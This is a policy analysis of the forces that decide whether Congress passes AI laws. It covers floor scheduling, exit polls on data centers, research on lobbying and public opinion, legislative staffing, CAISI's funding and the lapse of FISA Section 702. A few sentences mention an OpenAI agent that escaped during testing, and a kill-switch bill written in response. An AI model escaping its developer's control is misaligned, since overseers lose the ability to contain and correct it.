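Narrow bills do reach the floor, including some about AI. In July 2025 the House passed a bill for a pilot program to use AI in consumer product safety, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*. A bill on terrorists' use of generative AI was on the floor list that November, and one providing AI resources to small businesses was on it in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *House Agenda for the Week of Feb. 23* (2026)). These bills need a two-thirds vote in the House, so they tend to be ones that no company opposes, with the Take It Down Act as the exception.

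The AI Kill Switch Act is a narrow bill with strong powers, and it went to only one committee, Homeland Security. It would let the department order the slowdown or shutdown of AI systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, if their operators earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Lieu insists that it "can be done in a lame duck session." But the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, in systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the OpenAI breach that preceded the bill began inside a test, with an unreleased model.

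### Telling a moving bill from a stalled one

Forecasters can follow a bill on Congress.gov and in the House majority leader's weekly schedule, but some of the signs they find there are much more useful than others.

| Sign | How much weight to give it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Little, since chairs hold many hearings on subjects they never legislate on | Whether the hearing is on the bill itself or on AI in general |
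| Markup | Some; the CREATE AI Act has had two and is still not law | Which amendments the chair kept out, and whether sponsors left funding unsettled |
| Companion bill in the other chamber | More if the texts match, because one chamber can then accept the other's bill | Whether the two treat state law the same way |
| Floor slot | A lot, because leaders rarely schedule a bill they expect to lose | Suspension means leaders expect two-thirds; a special rule can mean a party-line vote |
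| Must-pass host | A lot, once the provision is in the final negotiated text | Whether party leaders and the committee with jurisdiction support it |

The order of these steps matters less than one might expect. The permitting bill skipped House markup and became one of the year's largest laws, while the ten Science Committee bills followed the usual order and were still waiting in November. The FRONTIER Act has had neither a markup nor a floor slot. If Trahan introduces her revised text and the new chair of Energy and Commerce schedules a markup of it in early 2027, that would be the first strong sign that binding federal rules for frontier developers are advancing.

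## Judging how far public support will move lawmakers

Leaders who keep an AI bill off the floor are betting that voters won't punish them for it. Polls are a poor guide to whether they are right, because people often treat a poll that measures agreement, salience or specificity as evidence about one of the others. Agreement is the share of people who say yes to an idea. Salience is how much the issue affects their vote. Specificity is whether they support a named rule, such as outside testing of new models, or only "regulation". An idea can have 80% agreement and change nobody's vote, and people who all want regulation can want incompatible laws.

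### What voters said in November 2026

The NBC exit poll is the best evidence that AI has become important to voters. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for the 56% total that commentators quote. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says the same question was about "AI and data centers". If so, a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of AI-designed weapons would have given the same answer, and only the second has much reason to care about duties for frontier developers.

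Voters could also call any number of issues "major." In the exit poll that CBS News (2026) published, about nine in ten said this of corruption and the cost of living, and voters picked the economy as the most important issue. By comparison, 56% is middling. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. The networks have long pooled their exit polling, so the CBS and NBC figures may come from the same interviews.

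In an NBC poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data center in their community. According to CBS, most Republicans felt the same way and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A Republican senator could reasonably conclude that voting against AI rules is politically safe.

Local opposition has moved some politicians. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced during 2026 that it would stop issuing new data center permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that some permits were still going out, and the state shut down its automatic permitting system. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a moratorium. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, and by one count they sided against the industry in all but one. These places are not typical, because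 opponents there cared enough to get a measure onto the ballot.

A poll by Hart Research for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026). Climate Power wants politicians to believe this, so the exact margin is somewhat doubtful. Such an advantage gives Democratic leaders a reason to talk about AI, but a party that is winning on an issue may be in no hurry to settle it with a bipartisan law.

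The evidence is thinnest on whether the public supports specific rules. In December 2025, Morning Consult surveyed 1,800 registered voters online for a group that promotes American manufacturing. *Voter Attitudes on AI Headed into 2026* (2025) reports that 73% thought data center projects should "maximize job growth by using American-made materials". The statement mentions a benefit and no drawbacks, so respondents had little reason to disagree. A poll that could predict votes in Congress would describe a specific rule and its drawbacks. For example, pollsters could ask whether the government should be able to block a model that fails a safety test even if a Chinese company releases a similar one first.

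The exit polls don't show which federal law voters wanted. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that data center regulation was not on most ballots, though it was in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Congress could respond by passing a law on who pays for data centers' electricity, which would satisfy many of these voters but leave frontier developers untouched.

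### How often popular changes happen

The main evidence on whether the American public gets the policies it favors comes from the political scientist Martin Gilens. His *Affluence and Influence* (2012) draws on 1,923 national survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether people favored or opposed a proposed policy change. For each question, his team estimated support at different income levels and checked whether the change took place within four years.

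Gilens and Benjamin Page reanalyzed 1,779 of these questions in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). When about 80% of the public favored a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. Gilens had already suggested that a change should become likely only when public support is well above 50%, because a bill must clear so many hurdles in Congress. If powerful interest groups want the change, modest public support may be enough.

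Proposed changes with overwhelming public support happened within four years 43% of the time, compared with 33% (588 of 1,779) for all proposed changes. Bashir (2015) reexamined the data and found that changes favored by neither the rich nor the average citizen still happened 23% of the time. Overwhelming support therefore goes with roughly twice the success rate of unpopular changes, but the odds of success are still a little worse than even.

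Gilens and Page are better known for claiming that average citizens have almost no independent influence. Several newspapers took this to mean that the United States was an oligarchy. The study measured average citizens' preferences by support at the 50th income percentile and economic elites' by support at the 90th, and added a measure of interest groups' positions. Each predicted policy change when tested alone. With all three in one regression, the coefficient was 0.76 for elites and 0.56 for interest groups, but for average citizens it fell from 0.64 to 0.03.

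Critics have found problems with Gilens and Page's method. The preferences of average citizens and elites had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after correcting for survey error, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate with a regression. Bashir simulated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of elites. The method still estimated average citizens' influence as essentially zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens and Page's full model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

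Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, used a simpler method and counted who won when the rich and the middle disagreed. Majorities of both groups were on the same side of 1,594 questions. On the other 185, the rich won 98 times and the middle 87, a gap that could easily be chance. But the government adopted 37% of the policy changes that only the rich favored, compared with 26% of those that only the middle favored.

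Enns offers an explanation for results like these in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*. Middle-income and rich people may support a policy at different levels but still rank policies in much the same order. For example, if 72% of middle-income people and 60% of rich people want more school funding, while 52% and 40% want a higher minimum wage, a politician who listened to either group would start with schools. Enns found far bigger differences between strong Democrats and strong Republicans than between income groups.

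The critics make a good case against the "no influence" claim, but their objections don't refute the effect of the status quo. By Bashir's own count, changes with at least 80% support among average citizens happened only 47% of the time, and changes with the same support among the rich happened only 52% of the time.

The rate for an AI statute should be lower than these figures, for two reasons. The surveys asked about particular proposals, so a poll showing that 80% want AI "regulated" isn't comparable. The data also include changes made without Congress, such as a federal agency's approval of the abortion pill RU-486. To use the Gilens figures for AI, a forecaster would need a poll showing very high support for something close to an actual bill. Passage would be more likely if strong partisans on both sides agreed, and if AI ranked high among voters' priorities, since Congress cannot act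 on all of them.

### Lobbying and the advantage of the status quo

Studies of lobbying tend to focus on famous disputes. To avoid this, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, sampled from the disclosure reports that lobbying organizations must file. They asked a lobbyist at each selected organization which federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing facilities, and the researchers followed each for about four years.

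Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 of them after four. When policy did change, the change was usually large, with 27 issues seeing significant change by the end and only 13 seeing modest change. On 62 issues, advocacy had begun before the study and continued after the first two years.

The side that spent more on lobbying won on only 52% of the issues, about the rate of a coin toss. One reason is that rich organizations tended to attract rich opponents, and most sides included both rich and poor members. Baumgartner (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, adds that existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so the wealthy should already have what they want. Large gaps in resources did matter, but they arose on only 19 issues.

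The table gives the team's estimates of a side's chance of success after two years, with other factors held constant.

| Side | In a weak position | In a strong position |
|---|---|---|
| Wants change, by resources | 17% (20th percentile) | 32% (80th percentile) |
| Wants change, by the administration's stance | 6% (defends the status quo) | 24% (does not) |
| Defends the status quo, by resources | 76% (20th percentile) | 94% (80th percentile) |
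| Defends the status quo, by the administration's stance | 29% (promotes change) | 88% (does not) |

The administration's stance makes more difference than money in both cases. The estimates rest on a small sample, since the administration actively defended the status quo on only 18 issues. Still, significant change happened on only one of those issues within two years and on three within four. An administration can also act without Congress. When Congress dropped a provision to let African countries use generic AIDS drugs, President Bill Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

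Public attention was a much weaker predictor. Issues that got more coverage and more discussion in government were hardly more likely to see change (the correlation was 0.11 after four years). Four of the seven most prominent issues did see significant change, but three of those four were major presidential initiatives, which probably attracted the attention. Salience here means attention in the media and in government rather than how much voters care, so the result does not prove that voters' priorities are unimportant, but it does suggest that heavy news coverage of AI is weak evidence that a law is coming.

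Baumgartner's account assumes that lobbyists fought over the status quo in earlier rounds. AI differs from most of the 98 issues because Congress had not yet written any rules when frontier developers' products appeared, so the developers have the defender's advantage without having had to win it. Supporters of regulation are also divided over state law. Advocates of change worked against one another on 22 of the 98 issues as well. The clearest sign that the developers' advantage was weakening would be the Trump administration actively promoting a particular bill. General support for safety from the president would be a much weaker sign.

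### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often beat large groups with a little at stake. If a rule costs five companies a billion dollars each, each has a reason to hire lobbyists. If the same rule makes 340 million people slightly safer, hardly anyone will travel to Washington to support it, and each person can hope someone else will.

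Frontier AI rules fit this pattern. The FRONTIER Act would put its heaviest duties on the few companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, and the benefit would be a lower chance of a catastrophe that most voters have never seen. Data centers follow the opposite pattern. Their noise, construction and higher power bills fall on particular towns, whose residents organize, while the benefits are spread over everyone who uses AI. This is probably the main reason AI entered the 2026 campaign through data centers.

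Olson's logic can fail because a sponsor can sometimes build a reputation by taking up a diffuse interest, as members have done on AI. Organized groups can also act for people who wouldn't organize by themselves. Soon after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups wrote to Schumer and Jeffries about who should chair the committees that handle AI. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that they asked for chairs who favor binding rules, oppose overriding stronger state laws and refuse money from industry super PACs.

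In the 98-issue study, alliances of citizen groups with unions or professional associations did about as well as the businesses they opposed, winning seven of 16 contests. Business won nine of its 11 contests with organized labor. If unions became the main force behind an AI bill, that record would be a reason for caution about its chances, though 11 cases is a small sample. A better sign for frontier AI rules would be lobbying for a testing requirement by groups with a lot of their own money at risk, such as hospitals, banks or insurers that had lost money to AI-enabled cyberattacks.

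### Fire alarms and policy windows

Members of Congress could inspect the AI industry for problems themselves, but this is slow, and voters seldom notice it. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared such inspection to a police patrol and argued that members sensibly prefer the fire-alarm approach that Kreps describes.

Public complaints work well for alerting lawmakers to problems with data centers, because neighbors can see the buildings, but they work badly when a model misbehaves inside a company's test environment. For example, the public learned of the OpenAI agent's escape from the company itself. If complaints are going to lead to a law, there should be repeated complaints from people who can trace a harm to a model, followed by hearings on a specific bill and then a markup. A burst of new bills after an incident is a weak sign that a law will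 pass, because introducing a bill takes a member very little effort.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes how a law can pass suddenly after years of failure. Kingdon pictured three mostly separate streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and public mood. Occasionally a crisis or an election opens a policy window, and somebody with a proposal ready can present it as a solution to the problem before attention moves on. Past disasters have opened such windows for drug and nuclear rules.

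The November elections may have opened a window for AI legislation other than the most developed bills. By Kingdon's account they should have opened one, because there is a visible problem, there are finished bills, and the House and Senate are changing hands. But voters are complaining about data centers, while the most developed bills deal with catastrophic risk from frontier models. The political change is also only partial, because Trump stays in office until January 2029.

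People usually recognize a policy window only after a law has passed, so the theory can be made to fit almost any outcome. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down in advance what would count as an open window. For binding frontier rules, a fair test is whether, within the same few months, a serious incident involving a frontier model leads the news, a committee chair schedules a bill that addresses it, and the White House does not oppose that bill.

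### What the industry wants and what its money bought

AI companies disagree about regulation, and several have asked for it. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, and Anthropic circulated its own safety bill in 2026. Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* reports that many companies, particularly the large developers, would rather have one federal framework than 50 state ones. A company that sells nationally has a legitimate interest in knowing which rules apply to it. Other companies have paid to defeat candidates who favor strict rules, and some argue that regulation would mostly protect the biggest companies from competition.

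Many organizations lobby Congress on AI. In February 2026, Legis1 counted 1,351 lobbying filings on AI from 475 organizations in the current Congress, including technology companies, trade associations, defense contractors and civil society groups. The count doesn't measure spending, since a brief filing and a multimillion-dollar campaign each add one to it. It also doesn't show what the organizations want, because it combines companies seeking a federal law, companies trying to stop one, and groups that want a stricter one.

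Industry demand can speed up a law. One of the 98 lobbying issues was an Environmental Protection Agency rule to cut sulfur in gasoline. Car makers sided with environmentalists because a report had found that cleaner fuel would reduce harmful emissions much more than alternatives such as redesigning engines. Oil refiners had trouble arguing against the evidence. The agency issued the rule, and the Bush administration later extended it to diesel fuel.

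The same case shows how industry support shapes what a rule requires. The car makers backed a rule that put the work on refiners. AI developers have similar reasons to prefer duties they already meet, such as publishing a safety framework, and to resist giving the government power to stop a release. Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to suspend a model to a federal judge, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary order it. There are reasonable arguments for requiring a judge, including protection against abrupt orders like the one Anthropic received in June. Requiring a judge would also make suspension slower, which suits developers.

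Many developers want federal law mainly to override state laws, and that demand may be weakening. Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said in the Fortune piece that lobbyists and legislators were coming to see preemption as a losing issue with voters, and that more than 250 state lawmakers had recently opposed it. Knapp also thinks the California, New York and Illinois laws increasingly work as a national standard. If he is right, companies have less to gain from a federal bill.

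In the 2026 midterms, several super PACs, committees that can raise and spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, backed candidates friendly to fast AI development. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that these super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. The advocacy groups that wrote to Schumer and Jeffries singled out Leading the Future, which they accuse of spending millions to derail oversight.

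These losses are weaker evidence than they look, because Democrats won almost everywhere that was close, and any group that mostly backed Republicans would have lost many races whatever it spent or said about AI. A super PAC can also get its way without winning races. If a member drops a bill to avoid a million dollars of hostile advertising, that won't show up in the election results. One interest group official told Baumgartner and colleagues that an ally in government voted the way the group wanted on a bill but would not press other members to do the same, because he wanted to raise money from high-tech companies.

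Bill sponsorship between elections can reveal this kind of influence. If members who won in 2026 despite industry spending sponsor strict bills, and members of both parties join them before the 2028 primaries, the threat of that spending has probably weakened. Public endorsements from the largest developers would also be informative if they name a bill and accept its penalties. An endorsement of "a federal framework" is about as vague as a voter's support for regulating AI, so it commits the company to little.

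## Assessing whether a legislature has the expertise and staff

Members of Congress who resist industry pressure still need people who can write an AI bill, monitor how an agency carries it out and revise it when the technology changes. Legislative capacity is the staff, expertise, time and money a legislature has for this work. When no law passes, it can be hard to tell from outside whether the legislature lacked capacity or will.

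What happens to a legislature's bills can show whether it lacks will or capacity. If members lack the will, finished bills are never scheduled for a vote. If they lack the capacity, they agree on a goal, but the text comes late, leaves basic terms undefined or gives the job to an agency that can't do it. The frontier AI bills of 2026 seem to be stalled mostly by a lack of will.

The permitting law supports that reading. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* describes a long, technical measure that changes project reviews under three environmental statutes, limits who can sue, revises nuclear licensing and requires new data centers to plan to pay for the extra electricity they need. The same Congress, with the same staff, wrote it and passed it within three months of its introduction. Permitting was a somewhat easier subject, because members had argued about it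 for years and the committees know the environmental statutes well. But the law does show that Congress can still write complicated legislation.

### The staff and money Congress has

The best long series is *Vital Statistics on Congress*, a data set kept by the Brookings Institution. These are its staff counts, rounded.

| Staff | 1979 | 1995 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | 2,000 | 1,250 | 1,150 |
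| Senate committees | 1,400 | 800 | 950 |
| House members' offices | 7,100 | 7,200 | 6,000 |
| Senators' offices | 3,600 | 4,200 | 3,900 |
| Congressional Research Service | 850 | 750 | 600 |
| Government Accountability Office | 5,300 | 4,300 | 3,000 |
| Office of Technology Assessment | 145 | closed | closed |

The committee rows matter most for an AI law, because committee staff draft the text and remember why the last attempt failed. House committees lost more than a third of their staff when Republicans took over in 1995, and their staffing has not recovered. A House member may employ only 18 permanent staff, a limit that dates from the 1970s, although the average district has grown by nearly half since 1980. Those staff spend much of their time on constituents' problems and communications.

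Staff also leave quickly. *Congressional Brain Drain* (2020), a report by Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira, found that staff had typically worked in Congress for about three years, and that about two-thirds expected to leave within five. The House cut its members' office budgets three years in a row from 2011. In 2022 it raised them by 21% and set a minimum staff salary of $45,000, which is still much less than an AI company would pay the people it hires.

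Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain new technologies to its members. The office cost about $22 million a year and published about 750 reports before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A board with equal numbers from each party chose its studies. The reports often took more than a year, which was too slow for many bills. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office with an appropriation alone. The House voted $6 million for that in 2019, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the money.

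The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has taken over part of the job of advising Congress on technology. It set up a science and technology assessment team in 2019, which grew to more than 100 people within a few years, so the claim that Congress has had no technology advisers since 1995 is out of date. However, this advice is vulnerable to budget cuts. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting the GAO's budget nearly in half, but Congress kept it level.

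AI may help legislative staff who are short of reading time. Legislators face more AI proposals than they can compare, so Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool that scores bills by how much weight they give to goals such as safety, national security and civil rights. They warn that commercial language models give different answers to different prompts, and that their scores seldom come with the value judgments behind them. Still, one aide with a current model can cover far more bills than an aide could in 2015, though using a model doesn't give the aide experience negotiating laws.

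### Whether capacity changes outcomes

In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016), Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower studied executive orders from 1905 to 2013 to learn when presidents bypass Congress. Before the 1940s, when Congress had little staff, presidents issued more orders if the opposing party controlled Congress. After Congress built up its committees, presidents facing an opposing Congress issued fewer, presumably because it could now find out what they were doing and punish them for it. Many other things changed around the Second World War, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the added capacity caused the shift. Bolton and Thrower's 2022 book, *Checks in the Balance*, adds evidence from governors and state legislatures.

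*Congress Overwhelmed* (2020), edited by LaPira, Lee Drutman and Kevin Kosar, collects the main research on the present Congress. Much of it draws on a 2017 survey of more than 600 staff. One chapter, by Jesse Crosson and colleagues, comes closest to measuring lawmaking. They matched staff employment records with scores of members' effectiveness, which give credit for each stage a member's bills reach and more credit for important bills. Members with more experienced legislative staff scored higher, and committee chairs gained the most. However, effective members may attract experienced staff, so the staff may not be the cause of the higher scores.

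But gridlock has persisted whatever the staffing. Binder found about 65% of the national agenda gridlocked in the Congress of 1991–92, when House committees had some of the largest staffs in their history. Conversely, Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935 with a few hundred committee staff across both chambers. More staff would not have won a 60th Senate vote on preemption or made a Speaker schedule a bill.

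In 1935 Congress could borrow the executive's experts, and President Franklin Roosevelt's officials drafted the Social Security Act. A legislature's own capacity matters more when it can't do this. From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will want rules that a Republican administration may not, and the Commerce Department is unlikely to write them for it. Industry is the other ready source of expertise. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff (2006) described lobbying as a "legislative subsidy", in which lobbyists do research and drafting for members who already share their goals. Anthropic's draft bill is an example.

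A legislature's expertise and staff are therefore mainly useful for predicting what a law will contain and whether anyone will enforce it. They should only slightly change the estimated chance that a law passes.

### From statute to enforcement

Most statutes tell an agency to write the detailed rules. The agency usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the important ones and get White House clearance for the final version. In 2009 the GAO found that 16 significant rules it studied took about four years on average, and the slowest took nearly 14. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline would give Commerce far less time, and agencies often miss such deadlines. Five years after the Dodd-Frank financial reform law passed in 2010, the law firm Davis Polk counted only about 63% of the law's 390 required rules as finished.

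Export controls move faster because Congress exempted them from most of these steps, which helps explain how Commerce could shut off Anthropic's models in a day. The exemption also removes most of the ordinary court review.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the 40-year-old doctrine of *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. In January 2025 a federal appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules, which depended on how the agency classified broadband under a 1996 law.

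When the Court heard *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as her example of a subject on which Congress would be bound to leave gaps. Under the decision, Congress can still let an agency fill those gaps by explicitly giving it discretion, for instance by telling it to define a term or set a "reasonable" limit. Courts will then check only that the agency stayed within bounds. Such a provision can be written in one sentence, so *Loper Bright* is less of an obstacle to a new AI law than to stretching old laws to cover AI. But if a sponsor settles a disagreement by leaving a word vague, a judge rather than the agency will now decide what it means.

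Enforcement also takes staff, and the best available evidence on this comes from the chip export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces those rules, has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, and has asked for 290 more, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). The article, from a conservative outlet, also cites a report in The Atlantic that the department had put some of these agents on Secretary Howard Lutnick's security detail. The department acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against him.

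Congress seems willing to increase the bureau's funding. The bureau received $235 million for fiscal year 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*. The committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million, a 76% increase.

Lack of money may not explain why the bureau's enforcement stalled. Four people familiar with the bureau told CBS News that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips had nearly stopped in 2025, and that frustrated agents began taking cases to the FBI (CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). Lutnick's spokesman called claims of interference "completely false". The sources are anonymous, but the department's additions to its export blacklist can be checked. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged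 AI chip smuggling* found that the department had last added companies on October 9, 2025. It added no more until November 23, 2026, during the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. An AI law passed in 2027 would depend on the same department, under the same president, for its first two years.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The U.S. government's main testers of frontier models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June 2026 that Congress had never authorized it by statute. A commerce secretary could therefore reorganize or close it without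 Congress's approval.

CAISI's troubles in 2026 had more to do with politics than with skill. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but reports that the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before Commerce acted against it, with little effect on the decision. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

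The center, CAISI, is also small. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in each of three fiscal years. A loan from a federal technology fund brought this year's total to about $15 million. By Transformer's count, Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The British institute found several of the flaws listed in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their latest models that summer, while CAISI is credited with none.

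The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorized $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The AI Security and Innovation Act, the part the House Science Committee approved, authorizes only $20 million and caps the number of technical experts the center may hire. When his attempt to raise the figure failed, Obernolte blamed uncertainty about the right amount. Transformer's sources point instead to a House rule that keeps such bills under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, then $20 million, though both explanations may be true. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the committee that the center could use more money and that testers can easily earn more at private companies. The committee's senior Democrat agreed that the center could use more money.

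The sponsor, the opposition and the White House all favor a stronger center, but it still had no statute in early December. $100 million is only about an eight-hundredth of the $81.1 billion in the Senate's spending bill for Commerce, Justice and science, so the obstacle is a budget rule and the lack of a place on the calendar.

Even a statute establishing CAISI would only permit spending on it, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Congress authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal year 2024 but appropriated about $9 billion. Obernolte argues that a statute would provide continuity between administrations (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*), which is a real gain. But a statute alone would not stop a White House from dismissing a director in the first week, or require anyone to consider the test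 results.

### Drafting a law that stays current

If Congress can't revise an AI law often, it can try to write one that needs less revision. The simplest way is to let an agency lower a threshold as well as raise it, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow. The statute would also need to let a new threshold take effect by notice after a short, fixed period, because a change that went through four years of rulemaking would be out of date by the time it was final.

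The FRONTIER Act also relies on licensed outside verifiers. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed this model, argues that private verifiers can keep improving their methods while the law sets only the goal, and that the government can revoke the license of any verifier whose work proves inadequate. Fathom also wants officials to be able to press companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objects that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

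A more basic problem is that the developer would hire its own verifier. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this arrangement on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their pollution auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the plants cut their pollution. Verifiers can help a small government staff oversee more, but only if the government keeps enough testers of its own, most obviously at CAISI, to catch bad verifiers.

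A trigger is a clause that gives an event a legal consequence without another vote. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, put one in the American AI Security Act, which they introduced on November 10, 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could extend it by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

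That clause protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but it also means that an understaffed agency approves models by default. American drug law once worked similarly. Under the 1938 act, a new drug could go on sale if the Food and Drug Administration did not object in time, and in 1962 Congress began requiring the agency's approval. For AI, what happens when the agency misses its deadline deserves as much attention as the test itself, particularly while there are few testers.

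### The lapse of Section 702

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it, which in theory forces legislators to update rules they would otherwise neglect. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a hard test of the idea. It let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new one at every renewal. Congress generally amended the law through these renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*.

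The sunset clause more or less worked for 16 years. The argument at each renewal was over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. Reformers never won a warrant requirement, but in 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law. Such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI had adopted its procedures before Congress required them, so the sunset was responsible for only part of the drop.

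The 2024 renewal of Section 702 lasted two years. In April 2026, Republican defections defeated a five-year extension and an 18-month one. The House then passed a version with modest reforms, but hardliners had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate would not accept. Congress settled for a 45-day stopgap, its second that month (KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026)). Before it expired, Democrats refused to extend the law as long as Trump's choice for acting intelligence director was Bill Pulte, a loyalist with no known national security experience. The House rejected a further extension 198–218, with 19 Republicans joining nearly all the Democrats, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). The law lapsed on June 12.

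Lack of expertise can't explain this, because members knew what they were voting on. Congress has specialist intelligence committees, members had debated the same question for almost two decades, and the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program. The deadline let each faction threaten the program to win concessions, even on complaints that had nothing to do with surveillance.

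Little changed the day after Section 702 lapsed, because the original statute had a transition clause. Orders in force when the law ended continue until they expire, and a court had approved a year of collection in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). Companies must still comply or risk fines of $250,000 a day (KIOS, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026). Collection can continue until March 17, 2027, after which the government would generally need a separate order, with probable cause, for each target. It had almost 350,000 targets in 2025. In November, the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees were pushing for renewal before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, held out for major reforms (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).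 As of November 18, it was undecided whether the defense bill would include the renewal.

Gridlock usually keeps existing laws in place, but if a law has a sunset clause, anyone able to block a bill can end the law by blocking its renewal. Section 702 lapsed even though the intelligence agencies supported it. Duties on AI developers would have weaker support and wealthier opponents, so their supporters should be wary of accepting an expiry date as a harmless concession.

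They might do better to put an expiration date only on the ban on stricter state rules. If that ban ended after three years and the duties on developers were permanent, companies that wanted uniform rules would have to ask Congress to renew the ban. That would give members a reason to reopen the law, and some leverage to fix its thresholds, without putting the duties at risk. Borrowing Section 702's transition clause would also help, so that a federal verifier's license or a company's approved safety framework stayed valid for a year if the next negotiation failed.

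## Measuring how long earlier technologies waited for a law

Section 702 had a deadline written into it, but Congress has no deadline for passing a first law on a new technology. The regulatory lag is the time between a technology becoming usable and the first binding law that responds to it. In Congress, it has ranged from eight months to more than 70 years, so someone who picks one or two examples can support almost any guess about AI.

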